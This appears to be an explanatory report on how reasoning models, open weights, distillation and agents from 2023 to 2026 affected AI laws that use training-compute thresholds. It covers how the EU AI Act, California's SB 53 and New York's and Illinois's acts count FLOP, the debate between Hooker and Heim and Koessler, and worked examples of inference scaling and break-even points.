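# How technical shifts in AI from 2023 to 2026 affected the rules written for it

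## What features of AI do the rules depend on?

Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have written rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. The rules typically require developers to assess the risk of a catastrophe, describe how they manage it, and report serious incidents. Each rule needs a feature that companies and regulators can use to tell which systems it covers. Most use the amount of computation that went into training the model. Over the same years, developers have changed how they build, run and distribute their models, and people disagree about whether these features still identify the right systems.

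Sceptics raise the pacing objection, which holds that AI changes faster than rules can, so a rule is obsolete by the time it takes effect. One reason is that a statute cannot simply regulate "dangerous AI", because no company would know beforehand whether it had to comply. The statute has to use a measurable stand-in that went along with danger when it was drafted, and that connection depends on the engineering methods of the time. Once engineers find other ways to make a model capable, the connection weakens, and updating the number may not restore it. The delay before a law takes effect makes this worse. New York's legislature passed its law on advanced AI in June 2025, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White.

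A rule that no longer covers the dangerous systems may also be worse than no rule, because the public still trusts it. Governor Gavin Newsom made this argument when he vetoed California's first such bill in September 2024. In his veto message, reproduced in the Washington think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, he warned that the bill might give people "a false sense of security" while the technology moved on. He added that small, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

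Some people who accept the premise still support regulation. John Bailey writes in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, that AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track" and concludes that lawmakers should start with mandatory transparency. But transparency laws also have to specify whom they cover. The three state laws that Bailey reviews, from California, New York and Illinois, are largely transparency laws, and all three use the same compute threshold to determine who must comply.

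A model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text across an enormous body of writing. In later reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt tasks and adjusts the weights so that successful answers or actions become more likely. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer. An agent is a model with tools and permissions, such as a web browser or access to a company's files, that let it carry out a task over many steps. Training and inference both use computation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one multiplication. The number 10^26, which appears repeatedly in American law, is a hundred million billion billion of them.

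Critics cite four shifts as proof of the pacing objection:

- Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, work through long intermediate steps before they answer, so a developer can buy better answers with computation at inference as well as in training.
- Developers including DeepSeek and OpenAI have published the weights of models close to the best available, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter them.
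- Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can pass on much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the computation.
- Agents take actions in the world, so the harm a model can do depends partly on the tools and permissions around it.

### Anchors and triggers

An anchor is the feature of an AI system, developer or event that determines what a rule covers. A trigger is the value or condition of that feature at which duties begin. In SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, training compute is an anchor and 10^26 operations is its trigger.

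The feature a rule depends on needs more than a link to danger. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a yearly review of its own definitions, in which reviewers must consider three things: whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the question is simple to settle, and whether outsiders can check the answer. A definition based on danger itself would do poorly on all three.

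The rules most often depend on training compute. The US state laws define a "frontier model" as a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks, whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A model trained with 9×10^25 operations falls outside the definition, whatever it can do. The EU's AI Act instead treats compute as evidence of capability. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to the strictest class, models "with systemic risk", if it has "high impact capabilities", and training above 10^25 floating-point operations creates a presumption that it has them. The recital behind the article, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. California's law has no equivalent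 power, though an earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general propose covering smaller developers, subject to a further act of the legislature.

Some AI rules depend on a developer's revenue as well as the compute used to train its models. In California, anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a short report when releasing it and must report the most serious incidents. Heavier duties, such as publishing and following a full safety framework, apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trained a very large model with investors' money would have only the lighter duties until its revenue passed that threshold. New York first defined large developers by compute, then replaced that definition with California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's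 *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

Some duties depend on when a developer releases a model. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and it exempts access given mainly for development or evaluation. The developer must publish its report on a model by the time it deploys the model. This requirement doesn't cover a model used only in-house, so the law separately requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

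Several rules also assume that somebody holds a model's weights and can keep others from getting them. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against theft. The clearest example was an American export rule of January 2025. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that the rule required a licence to send abroad the weights of a model trained on more than 10^26 operations, and that officials were to refuse applications by default. The rule applied only to closed-weight models, whose developers have not published the weights.

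Nearly all of these duties apply to the model, and few apply to the product or agent that someone builds with it. California's vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), counted a copy of a covered model combined with other software as a "derivative" and would have made the developer take care that derivatives, too, posed no unreasonable risk. SB 53 has no such category.

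Incident-reporting rules depend on which events they define as reportable. Three of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 count only if harm has already happened, while the EU's list also includes a serious cybersecurity breach, as CSIS notes.

The US federal government has meanwhile turned to a different feature, a model's cyber capabilities. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, calls for classified tests of these capabilities to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order sets up a voluntary review for such models.

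### The instruments

The American threshold of 10^26 operations began as a temporary figure. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters developers had to report, and to update the definition regularly. The 10^26 figure applied only until the Secretary issued a definition (Federal Register, 2023). The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered any cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, which at full capacity would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. CSIS traces most of the state bills' thresholds to this order and adds that it became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who settled on a figure ten times lower.

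New York and Illinois then adopted California's definitions almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both set the threshold at 10^26 operations and count fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and reinforcement learning towards the total. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, and many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

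The proposed treaty in the table comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty aims to halt AI progress, while the laws mostly try to monitor it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. It would set a separate limit of 10^23 for post-training, the stages after pretraining (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*). Nobody could gather more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

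| Instrument | Date | Anchor | Trigger | Status in December 2026 | Text or summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Training compute; cluster capacity | Over 10^26 operations; over 10^23 if mainly biological sequence data; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Revoked 20 January 2025 | Federal Register |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | June 2024 | Capability, presumed from training compute | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | In force | European Commission |
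| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Training compute and its cost | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million; for fine-tuning a covered model, at least 3×10^25 and over $10 million | Vetoed September 2024 | State of California |
| US export rule on model weights | January 2025 | Training compute; control over weights | Closed weights of models trained on over 10^26 operations | Withdrawal begun 13 May 2025, before the rule applied | Trade Compliance Resource Hub |
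| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Training compute; revenue; release; incidents | Over 10^26 operations; over $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 | State of California |
| MIRI's proposed treaty | November 2025 | Training compute; number of chips | Monitoring above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24; post-training ban above 10^23; 16 H100-equivalents | Proposal only | Scher and colleagues |
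| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | July 2026 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Illinois General Assembly |

President Trump revoked the executive order on the first day of his new term. The Commerce Department began withdrawing the export rule two days before it was due to take effect, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. Neither federal rule ended because it was obsolete, and no new kind of model had evaded the compute threshold in either one.

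Proposed international agreements vary far more than the laws do in their compute thresholds. Of the eight that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, only four name a threshold, and their outright bans start at points ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. An earlier review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), lists proposed thresholds as low as 10^21 FLOP. Most of this variation probably comes from disagreement about which models a treaty should cover, so it is weak evidence about whether compute is a good way to identify them.

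### Held, in need of a new number, or broken

Whether a technical shift has defeated a rule depends on what lawmakers meant the rule to cover. Two of the laws are unusually explicit about this. SB 53 instructs California's Department of Technology to recommend changes so that "frontier model" applies to models at the frontier of AI development, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced developers. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the EU's class as the most advanced models at a given time, plus any with an equivalent impact. In both cases, a model can drop out of the intended group without changing, because better models have appeared.

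An anchor can be in one of three conditions relative to a stated aim. It has held if it still picks out the systems it was meant to cover. It needs a new number if it no longer picks out those systems but a different number would. It is broken if no number would pick them out.

Suppose a legislature wants to cover the handful of strongest general-purpose models and sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Two years later, the five strongest models have each used between 3×10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, and no other model has used more than 5×10^25. The threshold still covers the models the legislature intended, even if every developer has changed its training methods in the meantime.

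Suppose instead that computation has become so cheap that forty ordinary chatbots have passed the law's trigger of 10^26 operations, while the five strongest models have all passed 5×10^27. The law now burdens forty companies it was never meant for. Raising the trigger to 10^27 would exempt them and still cover the five strongest models, so the anchor needs a new number. The trigger can also become too high. If better algorithms let the leaders train on 4×10^25 while everyone else stays below 10^25, the law covers nobody until the legislature lowers the trigger to, say, 2×10^25.

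Now suppose that four of the five leaders used more than 10^27 FLOP, but the fifth distilled its model from a rival's outputs using 10^24. Three hundred unremarkable models also used between 10^24 and 10^25, so any trigger low enough to catch the fifth leader would catch all of them too. If that model is the only exception, a regulator who can add it by hand, as the European Commission can, may keep the law working. If half of the leaders are built that way, training compute no longer works as an anchor for this purpose. In general, an anchor fails when the systems the law should cover and the ones it should leave alone are so mixed along the scale that no threshold separates them.

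Anchors without a number work the same way, except that lawmakers change a condition instead of a value. For example, a legislature can keep incidents as the anchor but remove from its definition of an incident the requirement that somebody be injured. But redrafting the definition will not help if the events the legislature cares about leave no trace that a developer could notice and report.

According to the pacing objection, the rules' anchors are broken, but much of the evidence for this would fit equally well with anchors that only need a new number. The two problems have different remedies. Updating the number faster doesn't fix a broken anchor. Where a new number is enough, the remedy depends on how fast someone can supply it, and most of these instruments have some procedure for that. The EU act obliges the Commission to amend the act's threshold when necessary to reflect the state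 of the art, while California's department can only send recommendations to the legislature. An anchor that needed a new number every few months would be useless in practice, even if it was not strictly broken.

A critic may also reject the aim itself, as Newsom partly did in his point about small, specialised models. In SB 53's findings, the legislature states that the law should track the frontier while sparing smaller companies behind it, but acknowledges that those companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation. If such a model caused a disaster, SB 53 would have missed it by design, because the compute threshold is meant to exclude small models.

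## Why was training compute chosen, and how is it counted?

Lawmakers chose training compute because a developer can count it before a model exists, and because general-purpose models trained with more compute had usually been more capable. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of training runs of many sizes.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law relates the compute spent on a model to its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The usual form is a power law:

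L(C) = L_min + a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, L_min is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b are positive constants that researchers estimate from training runs. Under the formula, every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the avoidable error. If b were 0.05, for example, a tenfold increase would cut the avoidable error by about 11%, and a hundredfold increase would cut it by about 21%. Because the curve is regular, a developer can fit it to cheap runs and forecast the loss of an expensive one before paying for it. The forecast assumes that the training method stays the same and that the developer sensibly balances model size against the amount of training text.

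Regulators care about what a model can do, but its abilities improve less smoothly with compute than its loss does. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic before performance jumped at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. Pistillo and colleagues answer that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, since a sum is either right or wrong. Either way, a legislature can't tell from a smooth loss curve how much compute it will take for a dangerous ability to appear.

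In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the fullest defence of these rules, Heim and Koessler (2024) concede that compute correlates only imperfectly with loss, as does loss with capability, and capability with risk. They therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, but still think it is the best measure available for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

### Why compute is convenient

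Much of the case for compute is practical. It is a single number that can be compared across chips. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9×10^20 operations if it runs at full speed for a week, so a company that knows how many chips it will use and for how long can estimate its total in advance. Companies make these estimates anyway because large runs cost millions of dollars. Nobody can reliably measure a model's abilities until the model exists, and a developer could train it to do badly on a particular test. Cutting compute to escape a rule usually means accepting a weaker model. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but Heim and Koessler regard that as ordinary technical progress, not evasion.

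Outsiders can in principle check the figure too, since cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and keep the records, but regulators still rely on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical means of verifying reported compute. Software that analyzes power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy on cooperative cloud systems, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

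Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a compute threshold can exempt universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a final training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, compared with $7 million for 10^25. These estimates exclude staff and experiments, and they assume a rental price that Heim and Koessler called optimistic.

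A fixed compute threshold becomes less selective as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10^26. If that happens, the thresholds will cover far more than a handful of leaders and will need to be raised.

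### Estimating the compute of a model

For a language model, the standard estimate of pretraining compute is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses on each piece of text. D is the number of training tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a word or part of one. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per active parameter per token.

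DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows why the word "active" matters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. The pretraining text ran to 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). So:

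6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a thirtieth of the American threshold of 10^26. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give about 6×10^25, six times the EU's threshold. The smaller figure is correct because the thresholds apply to operations actually performed, and the inactive parameters take no part in processing a token.

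The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula with total parameters, but only for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. They also accept a hardware estimate, which multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported needing 180,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s for each trillion tokens, or about 2.66 million for 14.8 trillion tokens. In an example for the similar H100 chip, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% use. With those values, DeepSeek-V3 would have used about 4.7×10^24 FLOP, over 40% more than the first estimate. The most likely reason for the gap is that the chips achieved less than half of their peak speed. DeepSeek could check this, but an outsider can only guess.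 Both estimates are well below 10^25, but for a model close to a threshold, a gap of this size could decide whether the law applied.

### What the laws count

The DeepSeek-V3 calculation covers pretraining only. Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators also count only pretraining, because the scaling laws they relied on describe that stage and because counting again after every round of fine-tuning would burden many small firms that adapt other companies' models. They also thought the later stages were too small to matter, usually around 1% of pretraining compute and up to 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. DeepSeek-V3's later stages were similarly small, at less than 5% of the 2.788 million chip-hours that *Reasoning Beyond Limits* gives for its whole training.

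The EU and California both count the later stages of training anyway. Under the European Commission's general rule, a provider should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission also treats everything the provider does to the model after the main pretraining run starts as work on the same model, so the total for an updated version includes the compute used for earlier versions.

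Synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, needed its own rule. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. But the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, since a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text.

*California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's copy of the statute, has a much shorter definition that counts "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model pretrained with 8×10^25 operations would exceed California's threshold if its developer later used another 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning.

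| Question | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Counted unless the data are publicly accessible | Not mentioned |
| Training the stronger model used in distillation | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | Not counted | Not mentioned |
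| Safety tests and failed experiments | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Permitted error in the estimate | 30% either way | Not mentioned |
| When the developer must know | Before the main pretraining run, with monitoring afterwards | When training begins, if the developer intends to pass the threshold |

The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider that expects to pass 10^25 must notify the Commission within two weeks, and its estimate needs only two significant figures. With the 30% margin, an honest provider can report 9×10^24 for a model whose true total is somewhat above the threshold. California's definition leaves more to the developer's judgement, notably whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts as part of "the original training run".

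The EU and California also differ in how they treat companies that modify somebody else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company normally takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 6×10^25 FLOP, the modifier becomes a provider above 2×10^25. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3×10^24 for a model in the strictest class. The limit is relative because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one on it. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a strictest-class model takes on the full set of safety duties. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might be that large, and called the rule "primarily forward-looking".

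SB 53 has no such fraction. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. On the most natural reading, a company that spends 10^24 operations adapting another firm's frontier model is not a frontier developer, because it did not itself use that much. The original developer keeps its duties, but there may be no one required to assess the adapted version.

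### Hooker's criticism and the first-filter reply

The main objections to compute thresholds were published before most of these rules applied. The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She wrote that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number, and that no model then in public use had passed the American threshold.

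She mainly argued that the link between compute and performance was already changing. She tracked models with fewer than 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard, where the best daily scores rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, with 180 billion. Better data, better training methods and distillation explained much of this, and developers could improve a finished model further by spending more compute when it answered. These comparisons show that parameter counts alone were a bad guide to performance. They don't show that compute had stopped mattering among the strongest models, because leaderboard scores are a weak measure of danger and Falcon was a poor model for its size.

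Hooker also objected that regulators were treating risk as a property of one model. Companies combine several models, give them tools and connect them to other software, and the combination may be able to do things that no single component can.

Another complaint was that nobody had defined how to count compute. The 2024 rules left unclear how to treat mixture-of-experts models or models made by combining others, which gave companies room to manipulate the figure. The Commission's 2025 guidelines settled much of this for Europe. For instance, developers must include the compute used to produce any weights they merge, and must count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.

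Hooker proposed replacing fixed numbers with a threshold that adjusts automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10%, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty relative to median income. That would keep the number of covered models predictable, but a company would find it harder to know before training whether its model would be covered, since that would depend partly on what its competitors released.

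Heim and Koessler replied directly to Hooker, arguing that compute should serve only as an initial filter to decide whose models regulators look at and who must run tests. They argued that the test results should then determine what safeguards a model needs. EU law already requires online platforms that pass 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, though user numbers similarly don't measure harm. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise calls the thresholds an "imprecise" way to pre-select models for scrutiny. On this view, the thresholds can be justified even if compute measures danger badly, because they are meant to select which models to examine.

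The reply works well for a harmless model above the threshold. Its developer has to do some testing and paperwork, and in the EU the developer can then argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer has to supply the evidence, and the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

The filter works less well for a dangerous model below the threshold, because it never selects that model for testing. The Commission could still designate the model, but only after learning of it by other means. Heim and Koessler accepted that the filter could miss such models, and suggested adding other measures as compute became a worse guide. They and Hooker therefore disagree largely about how many capable models fall below the threshold and how quickly that number grows.

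Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on predictions by Hooker and by Heim and Koessler. Hooker predicted that the compute models use when answering would make training totals misleading, that better methods and distillation would produce strong models below the thresholds, and that tools would add risks not reflected in a model's training compute. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and thought improvements made after pretraining were unlikely to let a model match others pretrained on orders of magnitude more compute.

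## Does inference-time compute make training thresholds miss capable models?

Within months of Hooker's 2024 paper, OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models. Since then, anyone who can run a finished model, including its developer, has often been able to get a better answer by using more computation on a question. None of that computation counts towards the legal thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, so a model could stay below a threshold and still perform like one above it. How much this matters depends on how far inference can replace training, what that costs, and who would pay.

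### How extra computation improves an answer

A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 uses about 7×10^13 operations to write a thousand-token answer, at about two operations per active parameter for each token.

The simplest way to use more compute at inference is to let the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. The model reads its earlier steps as it writes the next one, so it can break a problem into parts, keep track of partial results and go back when it finds a mistake. A prompt alone can produce this, but reinforcement learning makes it work better by rewarding chains that end in a right answer. A million-token chain takes at least a thousand times as much compute as a thousand-token answer.

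A developer can also have the model attempt a question many times and keep one answer. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a checker always recognises a correct answer, the chance of success in N independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time would solve it 92% of the time with 50 attempts. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would have a 0.5% chance with 50, and one that already succeeds 95% of the time has little to gain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, describes the same pattern, in which extra inference helps most when the model is competent but does not yet solve most of the questions.

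The formula assumes a reliable checker. Software can test a computer program or a formal proof, but nothing comparable exists for most essays or business plans. Without a checker, a developer can take the model's most common answer, which helps only if the model is usually right. On a question with two possible answers, taking the majority of eleven answers raises a 60% chance of being right to 75% but lowers a 40% chance to 25%.

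Search combines both methods. The model proposes several next steps, scores them, continues from the most promising, and returns to another branch when one fails. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Without search, the program had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. With search, it reached 5,185, while the best humans are in the low 3,000s. But branches are easy to score in Go because it has exact rules and a clear winner. For language models, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that tree search can be much slower than simpler methods and add little in some settings.

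These methods are older than reasoning models. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) explains that they took so long to become useful because earlier models produced weak attempts and lost coherence over long texts, and because users expected instant replies. The paper's mathematical model also reproduces a pattern that others had found in experiments, in which accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points until the curve flattens.

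### Measured gains

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart showing that the model's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, rose with the compute spent on reinforcement learning and with the compute spent on each question. In December 2024, OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored between 76% and 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. The o1 models had scored 25% to 32%, and smaller or earlier versions 8% to 13%. Ord notes that o3 used up to 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest of these models, o1-mini, and that scores showed no sign of a plateau. But o3 was also trained differently, so inference explains only part of the gap. Comparing o3's own compute settings, whose scores differed by 12 points, better isolates the effect of inference.

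The MIRI fellowship study that Ruiloba Portilla published in August 2026 has more recent curves of scores against token use. It combines estimates of training compute with public results on four benchmarks, which cover science, mathematics, expert knowledge and reasoning over long documents. For models from every half-year period, scores rose with the number of tokens and then flattened. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks their scores flattened at higher token counts. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget.

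The study also measures how much more inference models need when they are trained with less compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but the second token count is 14 times the first, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The difference in operations is probably smaller, because a model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters and so uses less compute per token. By a standard rule that Ord cites, a tenfold difference in training compute means about a threefold difference in parameters, so 14 times as many tokens would take only four or five times as many operations.

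That result comes from one test, and the amount of inference compute needed to make up for less training varies widely between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one was trained with nine times as much compute and scored higher at every inference budget. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, it gained five times as much from each extra token as the smaller model did. On tau2-bench, where models act as customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more per extra token.

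The study did not cover running a model many times and selecting the best attempt, so the plateaus it found are limits on how much a model gains from a single long attempt. Someone with a good way to check the results might get past them by running thousands of attempts, provided the model sometimes succeeds.

### Ord's argument and its two versions

In the Forethought essay of February 2025, Ord offered a rule of thumb for converting inference into the equivalent amount of training:

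effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it would perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. Its training compute would still be below every threshold in force. Ord concluded that this "threatens to break this entire approach" of training-compute thresholds.

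Ruiloba Portilla found the evidence for this example weak, but the exchange rates agree. Needing 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute to replace one of training compute is equivalent to Ord's rate of 0.7 orders of magnitude of training for each one of inference. They disagree about whether the rate holds across four orders of magnitude. Ord accepted that many techniques hit plateaus and expected developers to keep raising them. The 2026 curves show that the plateaus have moved outward but not disappeared.

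The essay's central distinction is between inference at deployment and inference during training. No threshold counts the extra compute used to answer users at deployment. During training, a developer uses a lot of compute running a model to produce good answers, then trains a model on them. The European Commission's guidelines count that compute towards the training total unless the resulting data are public, so this inference makes a model more likely to pass the threshold. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as on pretraining, which Ord puts at about 10^26 FLOP. Reinforcement learning includes running the model to produce attempts.

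Ord's larger worry about inference during training is that a developer could amplify a model with extra inference, train a new model to give the same answers without it, and repeat. AlphaGo Zero improved this way for 40 days and 29 million games. Nobody knows whether the loop would work as well for language models, and Ord had seen no successful example. If it did, a company could make rapid progress in-house without EU oversight, which in Ord's reading begins only when the company puts the model on the market. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance falls about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold with one outlying group removed. Long chains of reasoning are therefore becoming cheap enough to use as training data, but outsiders cannot tell from public data whether any company runs the loop.

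In October 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, published a revised version, Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). It keeps the example of 10^24 FLOP becoming 10^27. Ord now expects inference at deployment to "complicate" governance by thresholds, rather than "derail" it as in the first version. Ord argues that thresholds need not be abandoned because models trained with large amounts of compute also benefit from extra inference, and the most capable models will probably still be among them. The revised version also covers misuse in more detail. Ord argues that a thief who wants good answers to a few dangerous questions needs little inference, so more models become worth stealing.

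### A break-even example

Suppose Model A took just over 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 10^15 per query. Model B is equally capable, but it took 10^25 to train and uses 10^17 per query. The American laws cover A and miss B, and B also escapes the EU's presumption, which starts above 10^25. After q queries, the totals are:

A: 10^26 + 10^15 × q

B: 10^25 + 10^17 × q

They are equal when q = (9 × 10^25) / (9.9 × 10^16), which is about 0.9 billion.

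| Queries | Total for A (FLOP) | Total for B (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 0.9 billion | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 36.5 billion (100 million a day for a year) | 1.4 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^27 |

The hundredfold difference per query is at the high end of published estimates. If B needed 14 times as much inference compute per query as A, the break-even point would be about 7 billion queries.

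A small malicious user is always far below that point. Someone else has already trained B, and if the weights are public, the user needs compute only for the queries. A thousand queries take 10^20 operations, which a single A100 chip running at full speed could finish in under four days. Even MIRI's proposed treaty, the strictest instrument discussed so far, would allow anyone to keep 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, and those could finish in under two hours. For someone with a few hundred hard problems, the extra compute needed to use B is therefore trivial. Yet B's developer has none of the duties to assess and reduce the risk that A's developer has.

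Small budgets can already produce serious software attacks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test by the research group Epoch AI, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The test was not designed to separate the effect of extra inference from that of training. But software attacks suit heavy inference because an attacker can run each attempt and see whether it works. Attempts to make a biological weapon are much harder to check because the answer has to work in a laboratory.

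By contrast, a mass service answering 100 million queries a day with B would use 10^25 operations daily, as much as B's entire training. That would take about 370,000 A100s running at full speed, compared with 3,700 for A, and B would lose its advantage in total compute within ten days. A company expecting that many users would do better to train A, and developers do seem to make this choice. Ruiloba Portilla found that they increasingly train smaller models on more text than would be best if only training mattered, which makes training more expensive but each answer cheaper. Demand for cheap answers therefore pushes the training compute of popular models up towards the thresholds.

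### Proposals to regulate inference

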